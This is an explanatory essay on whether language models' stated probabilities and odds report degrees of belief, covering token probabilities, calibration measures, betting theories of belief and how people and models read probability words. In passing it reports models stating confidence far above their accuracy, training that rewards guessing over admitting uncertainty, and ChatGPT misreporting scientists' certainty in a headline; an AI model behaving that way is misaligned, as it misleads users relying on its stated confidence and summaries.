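# Do language models' stated probabilities and odds report their degrees of belief?

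## What does it mean for a language model to state a probability?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Most people use one as an assistant that answers questions, including questions about how sure it is of an answer. Suppose a woman writing a concert programme asks a model who composed the opera *The Bartered Bride*. The model answers "Smetana". She asks how sure it is, and it writes "90%".

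If a colleague had written that, she would take it as a report that the colleague was fairly sure but not certain. Whether she can read the model's "90%" the same way depends on what a degree of confidence is and how a model comes to write a number. It also depends on what "the model's confidence" means, since researchers use that phrase for at least three different quantities.

### Degrees of belief

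Everyday talk often treats belief as a yes-or-no matter, which leaves out how firmly a person believes something. The philosopher Michael Titelbaum's draft textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* gives the example of a physicist who believes both that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She stakes her life on the brakes whenever she drives to work, but she would not stake it on fusion. After reading about a new difficulty in reactor design, she still believes that fusion is viable, but less firmly than before.

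A degree of belief, or credence, is how confident an agent is in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Numbers are more useful here than "more confident" and "less confident" because the size of a gap can matter as much as its direction. Titelbaum imagines a job seeker who has one offer but would prefer another post. A friend tells her that she is more likely to get that post than the only other candidate. Before she turns down the first offer, she will want to know whether her odds are 51 to 49 or much better.

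A common objection is that people do not have numbers in their heads. Titelbaum replies that molecules do not carry numbers on their backs either, and physicists still measure the temperature of a gas. What matters is whether the attitude has enough structure for a number to describe it, and he grants that a precise figure may claim more structure than is there. He also places the number carefully. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that a party will lose an election has an attitude towards the party's losing, and 0.6 is the strength of that attitude. She need not have any belief about the figure 60%. To *say* "60%" she has to put the strength into words, which is a further step, and one that she can get wrong while being perfectly sincere. (An old tradition measures the strength by the bets she would accept. The model in the example faces no bet.)

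### How a model comes to write "90%"

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes for every token in its vocabulary a probability that this one comes next. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, go through the steps. The network gives each candidate token $k$ a raw score $x_k$, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

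$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. The program then samples one token, meaning it picks one at random according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. The program produces both "Smetana" and "90%" this way.

The scores are the product of training. Developers first adjust the network's parameters so that it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) writes the quantity to maximise as

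$$\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

the summed log-probability of each token given the ones before it. Nothing in this formula mentions truth or confidence. Both come in only so far as they help to predict what somebody wrote.

Post-training follows, using example conversations, human preferences or rewards. In one version, a program checks the model's answer against a known right answer and gives a reward when they match, and training raises the expected reward. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Such training can discourage a model from admitting uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual training and grading reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. For example, if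 a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero.

Because a language model samples its words at random, it can answer the same question with "90%" on one run and "95%" on another. Asked "how sure are you?", it might give the token "90" a probability of 0.5, "95" a probability of 0.3, and share the rest among other figures. These are the probabilities that the model will write each figure, not the figures themselves. Keeling and Street conclude that a single stated figure cannot directly indicate a credence, even if the model has one, because chance helps to decide which figure comes out. The spread of figures over many runs may be a better guide. How much this matters in practice will vary. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared the ratings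 a model gave along with its answers and the ratings it gave in a separate run with the same answers supplied in the prompt, and found a moderate correlation of 0.63, well below what one would want from a measuring instrument.

### Three quantities with one name

The opera question can show how far apart the meanings of "the model's confidence" may lie. The figures here are invented.

The *stated probability* is the number the model writes, here 90%. Many papers call it verbal or verbalized confidence. The *token probability* is the probability the model assigned to "Smetana" as the next piece of text, say 0.62. A researcher reads it from the output layer, before the random draw that selects the text. The *answer consistency* is the share of runs that give the same answer when a researcher asks the model the question many times, each time in a fresh conversation. If 55 of 100 runs give Smetana,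 30 give Dvořák and 15 give Janáček, the consistency of "Smetana" is 0.55.

Token probability and answer consistency are closely related. If the answer is a single token, the temperature is 1 and the model samples from its whole vocabulary, the share of runs that give "Smetana" approaches the token probability as the number of runs grows. If that probability is 0.62, a count of 55 in 100 would be within ordinary chance variation. But lowering the temperature breaks the link. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38. Halving the temperature changes these to about 0.73 and 0.27, so the runs agree more often although nothing that the model learned has changed. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is the least arbitrary choice.

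Differences in wording can also make an answer's frequency across runs differ from its token probability. If one run gives "Bedřich Smetana" and another "It was Smetana", a person counting answers groups them together, but a token probability belongs to one exact string. A longer answer also has a probability for each of its tokens, and researchers must choose how to combine them. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the joint probability, which is the product, so four tokens at 0.9 each come to 0.66. This makes long answers look doubtful merely because they are long. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) avoids this by taking the geometric mean, which is 0.9 for the same four tokens.

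An answer's token probability also depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only that text. The token score averaged 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability.

The stated probability has no fixed mathematical relation to either of the others and can differ greatly from them. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that a set of small models, tested on MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, stated confidence that averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above their token probability on the same items and 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. Gaps of that size should not be assumed for the largest current models, but they make the example of 90% against 0.62 look mild.

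It seems premature to treat token probability or consistency as the model's real confidence and the stated figure as a more or less accurate copy of it. A model can repeat an answer because every run takes the same mistaken shortcut. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, drew 50 samples per question on a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. When at least 80% of the samples from OpenAI's older model gpt-4.1 agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested the same models with and without a written chain of reasoning before the answer, and found that reasoning makes wrong answers more likely to coincide. In one model with 8 billion parameters, a higher answer probability went with being right when reasoning was off but with being wrong when it was on, so answer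 probability seems a poor measure of what the model really believes.

Liu and colleagues separate confidence, which concerns one answer, from uncertainty, which concerns the whole spread of possible answers. The consistency of "Smetana" would be 0.55 whether the 45 runs that did not give Smetana had all given Dvořák or had scattered over nine composers. The model's uncertainty would differ between the two cases, but "90%" cannot express that difference.

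The woman with the concert programme can easily get only the stated figure, because she cannot see the output layer and is not going to ask the same question a hundred times. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* recommends stated confidence partly because it is easy to obtain, but warns that its reliability depends strongly on how one asks for it.

### Odds

The model could also have answered in odds, which are the ratio of the probability for a proposition to the probability against it. Odds of $a$ to $b$ in favour correspond to a probability of $a/(a+b)$, so 3 to 1 in favour is 3/4, or 0.75. Odds against reverse the two numbers, so 4 to 1 against is 1/5, or 0.20. A probability $p$ corresponds to odds of $p/(1-p)$ to 1 in favour, so 90% is 9 to 1. A bare "three to one" could mean either 0.75 or 0.25, though a bookmaker who quotes it normally means odds against. Odds also spread out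 probabilities near the top of the scale, so an increase from 90% to 99% raises the odds in favour from 9 to 1 up to 99 to 1.

### Comparing the numbers with the answers

We can judge how good stated probabilities are without settling what they report. For example, suppose a model gives ten answers, states a 90% probability that each is correct, and gets seven right.

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match the share of its answers that are right. If it gives every answer a probability of 90% and 70% of them are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Real sets contain many different probabilities, so researchers sort the answers into groups of similar probability, often ten bins of equal width, and take the gap between average stated probability and accuracy in each group. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.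 In the example, all the answers fall into one group, so the ECE is 0.20.

The Brier score works statement by statement. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2 = \frac{7 \times 0.1^2 + 3 \times 0.9^2}{10} = 0.25$$

Lower is better. Nearly all of the 0.25 comes from the three wrong answers.

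Discrimination is how well a model's stated probabilities separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Neither of these figures measures it directly. It is usually measured by the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means every right answer received a higher probability than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. If all ten stated probabilities are identical, every comparison is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

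The measures can disagree about which model is better. Keep the same ten answers and change only what the model states about them:

| Stated probabilities | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% for all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 95% for five right answers, 85% for the other five (two right, three wrong) | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

The model that always writes "70%" is perfectly calibrated, but its stated probabilities don't help anyone find the three mistakes. Only the model that writes 95% and 85% helps with that, even though it has the worst calibration error of the three models. How real models score on these measures is an empirical question.

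### What the "90%" is about

A program that printed "70%" without processing the question would have scored just as well in the second row. So good calibration does not establish that a number reports anything inside the program that produced it. Keeling and Street report a related worry from the machine-learning literature that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. A model could also imitate people who are not calibrated. If people who have just named a composer tend to write "90%" when asked how sure they are, a program trained to continue text may learn to write it too, however likely its own answer is to be right.

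The "90%" might give us information about a state of the model, about the world, about how people write, or about more than one of these.

The answer matters in practice to the programme writer. Suppose that printing the wrong composer would cause her as much trouble as looking up five composers. At 90%, the expected trouble from trusting the model equals half a look-up, so she lets the answer stand. At 0.62 or 0.55 it equals about two look-ups, so she should check. If the "90%" matches how often the model is right, she can use it as a success rate for the kinds of question on which someone has tested the model, but not necessarily for other kinds. If it depends on a state of the model that varies with how much relevant information the model has, it should drop when she asks about a more obscure opera on which nobody has tested the model. If it only follows how people write, she may get "90%"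 for that opera too, even when the model names the wrong composer.

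## Can a stated probability report a degree of belief when no bet is offered?

The programme writer would ask a colleague how sure he was without offering him a bet, and would think she had learned something from his answer. An influential tradition makes that harder to explain than it looks. On this view, a person's degree of belief depends on which bets they would accept, so a probability stated with nothing at stake is at best a prediction of how the speaker would bet. A language model's "90%" seems even less able to report a degree of belief, because the model has no money to lose.

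### Belief as a betting price

In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey considered whether the degree of a belief could be how strongly a person feels convinced. He rejected this because people feel next to nothing about the things they take most for granted. He looked instead at how far a person is prepared to act on the belief. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti reached similar ideas independently and set them out in "Foresight" (1937).

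Betting is the simplest case. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if Smetana composed *The Bartered Bride* and nothing otherwise. If the colleague's degree of belief that Smetana composed it is $x$, the ticket is worth $x \times £1 + (1-x) \times £0 = £x$ to him on average. In an exercise from the textbook chapter *Probabilism*, someone who is 0.8 sure of rain can pay 70p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. She would gain 30p with probability 0.8 and lose 70p with probability 0.2, an average gain of 10p, so she should buy. The chapter then reverses the reasoning to find an unknown degree of belief, by asking for the highest price the person would pay for the ticket.

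De Finetti's version is stricter. The person names one price, and an opponent chooses whether she must buy or sell at it. Naming a low price in the hope of a bargain is risky, because the opponent can make her sell at it.

These prices have to obey the rules of probability, or the opponent can guarantee himself a profit. Suppose the colleague prices the tickets on "Smetana composed it" and "Smetana did not compose it" at 60p each. The opponent sells him both for £1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay £1, so the colleague loses 20p whoever wrote the opera. If he had priced each at 40p, the opponent would have bought both for 80p and collected £1.

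The same trick works against prices that break the rule for adding probabilities. Suppose the colleague prices Smetana at 50p, Dvořák at 30p and "Smetana or Dvořák" at 70p. The opponent sells him the two separate tickets for 80p and buys the combined one from him for 70p. Whatever the truth, the payments on the tickets cancel out, and the colleague loses 10p. Prices that obey the rules can't be combined into a sure loss of this kind.

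A person who says "60%" twice without betting does not lose 20p, but Ramsey thought the loss was a symptom of inconsistent valuations. Owning both tickets is the same as owning £1, yet the colleague values them at £1.20 when they are offered separately. His valuations depend on how the options are described, which is a fault whether or not anyone exploits it. It is also a fault in speech, because a listener who hears "60% that he did" and "60% that he didn't" cannot plan on the basis of both.

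### Where betting and belief come apart

The price a person will pay depends on more than how sure he is. Suppose the colleague is 0.9 sure, has £100 to his name, and gets the same benefit from any doubling of his money. He should offer no more than about £80 for a ticket that pays £100, because losing most of his money would hurt him so much. Anyone who read his degree of belief from that price would put it at about 0.80. Smaller stakes reduce this error. If the ticket pays only £1, his price comes within a tenth of a penny of 90p, but he may not think carefully about so small a sum.

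Ramsey knew of this problem and did not base his theory on money. He first looked for a proposition that a person believes to degree one half. She believes a proposition to that degree if she does not care which of two unequal prizes she gets if it is true and which she gets if it is false. He could then use this proposition to measure how much she values different outcomes, and use those values to work out her other degrees of belief. This method handles the diminishing value of extra money, but not a person's dislike or enjoyment of gambling itself.

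The offer of a bet may also change the belief. If a stranger at a party offers the colleague good odds against Smetana, he will wonder what the stranger knows. Ramsey compared this to measuring an electric field with a charge that disturbs the field. Rabinowicz and Eriksson, in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, treat this problem as fundamental, because whether a person would accept a bet depends on the degree of belief she would have if someone offered it to her, which may differ from the one she has now. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* traces the various cases to a possible difference between how strongly she believes a proposition and how strongly she believes, given that she will have the chance to bet on it, that it would be true if she did. The clearest examples are probably propositions about the bettor. A man may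 be only 0.3 sure that he will finish a marathon, but much surer that he would finish it if he bet his savings on it.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007), imagine a Zen monk who looks across a valley and is confident about which mountain he sees, but who is indifferent among all outcomes. He doesn't care whether a bet pays, so he has no price for one, yet he still seems surer of some things than of others. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that attempts to reduce degrees of belief to betting, or to preferences more generally, fail, and that we should take the notion as primitive. That may be right about people, whom we already know to have degrees of belief, but it is less help with a language model, because we would like some way to find out whether it has them.

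Ramsey also offered a measure that needs no bookmaker. He imagines himself at a crossroads, fairly sure which road is right, when he sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. The surer he is, the shorter the detour he will make. Let $r$ be the value of arriving by the right road, $w$ the value of taking the wrong one, and $f(d)$ the cost of walking a distance $d$ to ask. If $d$ is the longest detour he would make, his degree of belief $p$ that he already has the right road is

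$$p = 1 - \frac{f(d)}{r-w}.$$

This still depends on what he would do given what he wants, so it wouldn't cover the monk either. But it doesn't involve gambling, so most of the objections about money and wagers don't apply.

### Behaviourists and mentalists

Keeling and Street distinguish two accounts of the credences that a stated probability might measure. Behaviourists treat credences as formal constructs that a theorist derives from an agent's choices. In the classic result, the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy certain consistency rules, we can represent the agent as maximising expected utility relative to exactly one credence function. Mentalists treat credences as psychologically real states that, together with what the agent wants, explain the agent's choices.

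Ramsey changed his reading of subjective probability within three years. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he replaced the psychological reading in "Truth and Probability" with one on which subjective probability is a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. De Finetti's readers still dispute whether he meant the bet to define degree of belief or only to measure it.

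Behaviourism is attractive for language models because it lets us ignore what goes on inside them, but it has limits. Savage's theorem applies only to agents whose choices are consistent enough, so it yields no credence for a model whose choices are not. The theorem also picks out a unique measure of belief only if we assume that the agent maximises *expected utility*. The philosopher Lyle Zynda showed in 2000 that the same preferences fit a different measure of belief, one that runs from 1 to 10, say, and breaks the rules of probability, as long as we also change the rule for combining belief and desire. If a number is supposed to explain a choice, it matters which of these descriptions matches something in the agent.

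Keeling and Street argue that researchers who ascribe credences to language models mean this in the mentalist sense. One reason is that these researchers cite a model's stated confidence and how often an answer recurs as evidence, whereas a behaviourist would cite consistent choices. Another is that they say a model's confidence gives insight into how it processes a question. A construct computed from the model's choices, with no causal role inside it, could not give that insight. Keeling and Street add that researchers have in mind the same kind of state that people have, realised in a computer instead of a brain. This requires that a credence be identifiable by its role in a system, not by what the system is made of. As Keeling and Street point out, one can accept this requirement and still deny that models have conscious experience.

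Keeling and Street also consider a more deflationary reading, on which engineers only want useful figures and "the model's confidence" is shorthand for whatever figure they get from the model. Many users would be content with that. Keeling and Street cite against it researchers' own stated aim of training models to be honest about their internal states. That aim makes no sense if the model has nothing to be honest about.

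This seems right as an account of what researchers mean, but it doesn't show that the researchers are right, and Keeling and Street don't claim that it does. They think it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. They don't count models' own statements as evidence, because training makes models mimic human language through mechanisms unlike those behind human speech. A person's "I'm fairly sure" is normally evidence that they are fairly sure because of how it is produced, and a model may produce the same words differently.

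If mentalism is right, a bet is one kind of evidence for a degree of belief and has no special authority. A statement could also be evidence, but only if something connects its words with the degree of belief.

### Saying "three to one" with nothing to win

The philosopher David Lewis bases his account of what connects words with beliefs on convention ("Languages and Language", in Gunderson, ed., *Language, mind, and knowledge*, 1975). Driving on the left is a convention in Britain because nearly everyone does it, everyone expects the others to do it, and that expectation gives each driver a reason to do it. People also prefer that everyone conform, given that most do. Driving on the right would have worked as well if everyone had done that instead. All of this is common knowledge.

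A language is more complicated than a rule of the road because speakers and listeners do different things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis holds that a community uses a language L when it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in L. Speakers are truthful if they say only what they believe, and listeners are trusting if they come to believe what they hear, with the words in both cases having the meanings L gives them. Each side has a reason to follow the convention because the other does.

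Put this way, Lewis's account concerns flat assertions, but it extends fairly naturally to graded ones. A speaker is truthful with "three to one that it's Smetana" if she says it only when her degree of belief is near 0.75. A listener who trusts her comes to believe that it's Smetana if she says "it's Smetana", but if she says "three to one", he comes to believe that her degree of belief is near 0.75. How far he then moves his own degree of belief towards hers depends on how much he thinks she knows about opera. The programme writer would move a long way for a Czech musicologist and hardly at all for a child, even if she thought both were sincere.

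Bookmakers provide good evidence that the meaning of "three to one" is a convention. They quote odds against an event, so their "three to one" means a probability of 0.25, while people who quote odds in favor use it to mean 0.75. Both uses are equally correct among people who expect them, but someone who moves between the two groups needs to know which one she is in.

People can understand stated odds even when no bet could be settled. A historian can say that it is three to one that a letter is a forgery when no test will ever settle the question, and her readers understand her. They need a sense of where 0.75 lies between a toss-up and certainty, which they can get from coins, dice and weather forecasts. A defender of the betting account might say that because the odds vocabulary comes from betting, "three to one" means that the speaker would stake three pounds to win one. But a term can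 outgrow its origin, as "horsepower" did when engineers used it for engines. A listener can still work out which bets would be fair if the speaker means what she says.

A tougher objection is that people who bet can lose money by exaggerating their confidence, while people who only talk risk no such loss, and they do exaggerate to win arguments or sell houses. On Lewis's account, though, speakers have reasons other than money to be truthful. Most want listeners to go on relying on them, and they usually want the listener to have the right picture. Even an estate agent who exaggerates by saying he is "ninety per cent certain" about planning permission is exploiting the convention of truthfulness, since the exaggeration works only because buyers normally take such words at face value. The objection does show that graded speech is weaker evidence of belief when the speaker has something to gain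 from sounding sure.

### "I am 70% sure" and "it is 70% likely"

These two sentences make different claims, though they seem interchangeable in conversation. If the colleague says "I am 70% sure it's Smetana", he describes himself. The programme writer can reply "No, it's Dvořák" without contradicting him, and "No, you aren't" would be an odd reply unless she doubted his sincerity. If he says "It's 70% likely to be Smetana", she can answer "No, it's much less likely than that", and she is then disagreeing about the opera, not his state of mind.

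The second sentence can't describe a chance, as "it's 50% likely to land heads" may, because somebody composed the opera in the nineteenth century and no chance process remains to be settled. It might describe what the evidence supports, or it might not describe anything. Seth Yalcin and Sarah Moss have developed versions of the latter view, a form of expressivism, on which a speaker who says "probably p" expresses a degree of belief without saying that she has it. Roughly, in Moss's *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), the speaker asserts a condition on probability assignments, which an assignment meets if it gives p a probability above one half. A listener who accepts the assertion adjusts his own degrees of belief to meet that condition, and he need not form any belief about the speaker.

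Yalcin's "Epistemic Modals" (2007) gives a test for whether "might" only describes what the speaker knows. We can easily follow the instruction "Suppose it is raining and I don't know that it is raining," but not "Suppose it is raining and it might not be raining." If "might" only described the speaker's knowledge, we would expect the second to be as easy as the first. The same contrast appears with probability. We can easily suppose that Dvořák composed the opera and that the colleague is 70% sure he didn't, but it is much harder to suppose that Dvořák composed it and that he probably didn't.

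This section doesn't need to settle whether expressivism is the right theory of "probably." A speaker who sincerely says either sentence does so because her degree of belief that it's Smetana is about 0.7, so either can be a report in the broad sense of a statement that depends on the speaker's degree of belief and conveys it through a convention. The sentences do differ in what counts as a mistake. "I am 70% sure" is wrong if the speaker's degree of belief is 0.4, whether or not it's Smetana. A listener can criticize "It is 70% likely" if the evidence points elsewhere, even when the speaker has expressed her own view exactly.

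A model may also base the two sentences on different information. It could write "it is 70% likely that my answer is right" because its training text included test results for similar models on similar questions, and it applied their general success rate to its own case. People do the same when they say that they usually get composers right. But such a figure might leave out anything specific to this question, including how well the model knows this opera.

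### When the bettor is a language model

Suppose a researcher tells a model, "You have £100, and this ticket pays £1 if your answer is right. What will you pay for it?" and the model writes "85p". This may seem to be better evidence of a degree of belief than "90%", because on the betting account a degree of belief consists in the price one would pay for such a ticket.

There are good reasons to doubt that offering a language model a bet would measure its degree of belief any better. The stake is just more text in the prompt, and the model gains or loses nothing when it writes "85p". It samples that price one token at a time, just as it samples "90%", so Keeling and Street's worry that a model's statements could reproduce what people write in such situations applies equally to its bets. Human text contains plenty of gambling and plenty of warnings against it, so a refusal to bet may reflect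 no doubt about Smetana. If "90%" is already in the conversation, the model may just calculate the price from it. Offering a bet can also change the degree of belief it is meant to measure, and this problem is worse for models than for people. Kim and Kang found that the probability of a fixed answer changes a great deal with the text before it, and the offer of a bet adds to that text.

The price a person will pay for a bet reveals her degree of belief only because she cares about money or something else. If a model wants nothing, its choices between bets reveal nothing about how sure it is, on any version of the betting account. It could still have degrees of belief, as could a monk who wants nothing.

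But choices can show something that a single statement can't. To choose well among bets, a system must combine how likely an answer is with how bad a mistake would be, and a mere habit of writing "90%" after naming a composer would not do that. Ramsey's crossroads suggests a way to test for this without money. An experimenter could let the model look up the composer, tell it in separate conversations that printing the wrong name would be as bad as having to do two, five or twenty look-ups, and record when it looks the name up. If a mistake is as bad as $M$ look-ups, the model should look the name up when its degree of belief in its answer is below $1 - 1/M$. If it answers at once when $M$ is five but looks the name up when $M$ is twenty, its choices fit a degree of belief between 0.8 and 0.95, and a statement of "90%" in another conversation would agree with them.

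If a model searched more readily on questions where it stated less confidence, that would be some evidence that its stated probabilities report degrees of belief, because habits of phrasing and habits of checking need not coincide. The evidence would be stronger if the pattern held across many questions. A sceptic could still say that the model imitates a person who behaves consistently. But the more situations the imitation covers, the more the model needs some graded quantity to produce it, and at some point the sceptic is describing something close to a degree of belief.

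There is one setting in which a model's figure does carry a stake of sorts. De Finetti later came to prefer a method in which the person states a number $q$ and pays a penalty equal to the squared distance from the outcome, which is the quantity that the Brier score averages. If her degree of belief is $p$, she expects to pay

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2,$$

and this is smallest when $q = p$, so she does best by her own lights if she states exactly what she believes. Developers can apply such a penalty in training. It changes the network's parameters, which is more than a sum of money in a prompt can do. However, it favours figures that match the outcomes, whatever produces them, and it is over by the time the programme writer asks her question.

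Taken alone, a model's answer about a hypothetical bet seems to be no better evidence of its degree of belief than a plain "90%". The evidence is stronger if the model's statements fit a range of its choices. A bet is one way to produce a choice, but it may not be the best. Experiments can test whether models' statements and choices fit in this way.

### Four conditions for a report

If neither a bet nor a statement is enough by itself, we need to say what would make a stated probability a report of a degree of belief. None of the authors above gives the following list in this form, but each item corresponds to something in their arguments.

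1. The model has a graded state about the proposition: something inside it varies by degrees with how strongly the model takes the proposition to be true.
2. The statement depends on that state. Had the state been weaker, with the question and the request for a figure unchanged, the model would have tended to state a lower figure.
3. The words follow a shared convention, so that "90%" goes with the degree that people who read it would expect.
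4. The same state guides other behaviour, such as whether the model looks something up, hedges, or gives way when someone objects.

The mentalist reading requires a graded state, which a program that prints "70%" whatever one asks does not have. A language model's next-token probabilities don't automatically amount to such a state either, because, as Keeling and Street explain, they attach to pieces of text, while a degree of belief attaches to a proposition. Asked whether Smetana composed the opera, a model may spread its probability over "Yes", "Sure", "No", "probably" and words that don't answer the question at all. Adding up the synonyms for "Yes" and the synonyms for "No" and taking the ratio helps a little, but there is no obvious way to count "probably". If "Yes" has 20%, "No" 10% and "probably" 60%, leaving "probably" out gives 0.67 and counting it as a yes gives 0.89. Rephrasing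 the question also changes the figures. A graded state about the opera would have to be more stable than these probabilities, though it might well help to produce them.

Dependence addresses the worry that a model's statements have some other origin, and it requires more than correlation. Suppose a model writes lower figures whenever a question contains an unfamiliar name, and also tends to know less about unfamiliar names. Its figures would correlate with its internal state without depending on it, and they would mislead the programme writer about a famous opera that the model happened to know little about. Because each figure is partly a matter of chance, the condition must apply to the whole distribution of figures the model might write, so a single "95%" where "90%" was more likely is no more a failure of reporting than a slip of the tongue is.

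A model could meet every other condition for reporting its degrees of belief and still mislead readers by not using the figures in the conventional way. Suppose it writes "90%" when it checks, hedges and gives way like someone who is 0.6 sure, and "99%" when it acts like someone who is 0.8 sure. A researcher who knew this could translate the figures and learn a great deal from them. The programme writer doesn't know it, so she would let the name stand when she ought to check, as if she had taken a bookmaker's "three to one" the wrong way round. Her decision depends on the match between words and degrees. Lewis's full account of convention also requires the parties to have expectations about one another, and whether a model can be a party in that sense is a further question.

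The requirement that the state guide other behaviour keeps what was right in Ramsey's approach. Without it, a quantity in the network that varied with the question and determined the stated figure, but did nothing else, could count as a degree of belief, which would be strange.

This condition should be read broadly enough to count effects other than actual choices. Otherwise, one could object that it brings back behaviourism and excludes the monk, whose degrees of belief lead to no choices. The monk would be more surprised to learn that he was wrong about the mountain than about the name of the valley, and he draws conclusions from what he is sure of. If he came to want something, his degrees of belief would affect how he pursued it. Effects like these should also count for a model, and no single one is necessary. It is hard to say how many are enough, and there may be no precise answer.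 The same is true of the other conditions, each of which a model can satisfy better on some subjects than on others.

A stated probability does not have to be well calibrated to report a degree of belief. An overconfident man who says he is 90% sure, and is, reports his degree of belief accurately even if he is right only half the time. Good calibration is also not enough, because training could match a model's figures to its success rates without anything that guides the model's other behaviour helping to produce them. Nor do stated probabilities have to follow the rules of probability, since people break those rules and still tell each other how sure they are. But if a model often says "60%" of both a proposition and its negation, it becomes difficult to say which degree of belief it could be reporting.

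## Do language models use odds and probability words as people do?

A stated probability can report a degree of belief only if the speaker and the reader attach roughly the same degree to the words. People often attach different degrees to the same words, so it would be unfair to expect perfect agreement from models.

### What people mean by "likely"

In March 1951 a US National Intelligence Estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who belonged to the board behind the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, much higher than the official had assumed. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant. They had all approved the wording, but their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 up to 80 to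 20.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded with a table. They first tried to attach odds to eleven phrases, but decided that these distinctions were too fine for the evidence analysts usually have and settled on five. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" 30% and "almost certainly not" 7%, each give or take 5 to 12 points. Kent used the table a little loosely. He lists "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", but tells readers that it means about three to one against, or 25%.

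David Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, who chose percentages for a list of such expressions. Some of the analysts' answers were:

| Expression | Most frequent answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|
| almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| probably | 75% | 90% |
| likely | 70% | 83% |
| unlikely | 20% | 80% |
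| possibly | 50% | 53% |
| serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

So the analysts agreed on what "probably" and "unlikely" meant, but hardly agreed on "possibly". Kent had noticed that people use "possible" to mean either anything between impossible and certain or something with fairly low odds.

Speakers differ in what they mean by a probability word, and even a single speaker's word covers a range of probabilities. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the Vague Meanings of Probability Terms*, represent this range with a membership function, which scores how well each probability from 0 to 1 fits the word. Someone's "likely" might fit 0.7 fully, 0.55 partly and 0.2 not at all. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several literature reviews suggest that each person uses these words consistently but that people differ a good deal from one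 another, though some studies dispute the consistency.

The meaning of a probability word can also depend on the event it describes. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less when the event was an avalanche. One put it at 8 slopes in 100, a chance that may well seem high to someone deciding whether to cross a slope.

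Organisations have tried to standardise the meanings of probability words. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66 to 100% on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) scale and 60 to 90% on NATO's. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites research in which people's readings of the IPCC's phrases often disagreed with its table, and showing them the table reduced the mismatch only slightly.

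How loosely people can use a probability word and still report their beliefs with it depends on what the listener has to decide. Suppose that a wrong composer would cause the programme writer as much trouble as five look-ups, so that she should check any answer with a probability below 80%. If a colleague says "almost certainly", she can leave the name unchecked, since nearly everyone means 80% or more by it. "Probably" leaves her unsure whether to check, but this does little harm, because checking and not checking cause about the same trouble on average when the probability is close to 80%. "Serious possibility" is much worse, because the speaker could mean 80% or 20%. If he means 80%, trusting him causes as much trouble on average as one look-up, and if he means 20%, as much as four.

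### How models read the words

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested how people and models interpret 14 expressions of uncertainty. They told 94 people, for example, that Maria believes it is "likely" that her boss has two pets, and asked how probable Maria thinks it is. They then put similar questions to ten models, and seven translated the expressions into numbers much as people did.

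The models did worse when they already had a belief about the statement. They gave the speaker's words a higher number if the statement was true than if it was false, and this effect was much larger than in people. Belem and colleagues illustrate the problem with two news passages in which scientists find something "probable". In its headline for the passage on climate change, ChatGPT wrote that the scientists "conclude" it, but for the passage claiming that vaccines cause autism, it wrote of a "possible link". The second headline misreports how sure the scientists in the passage were.

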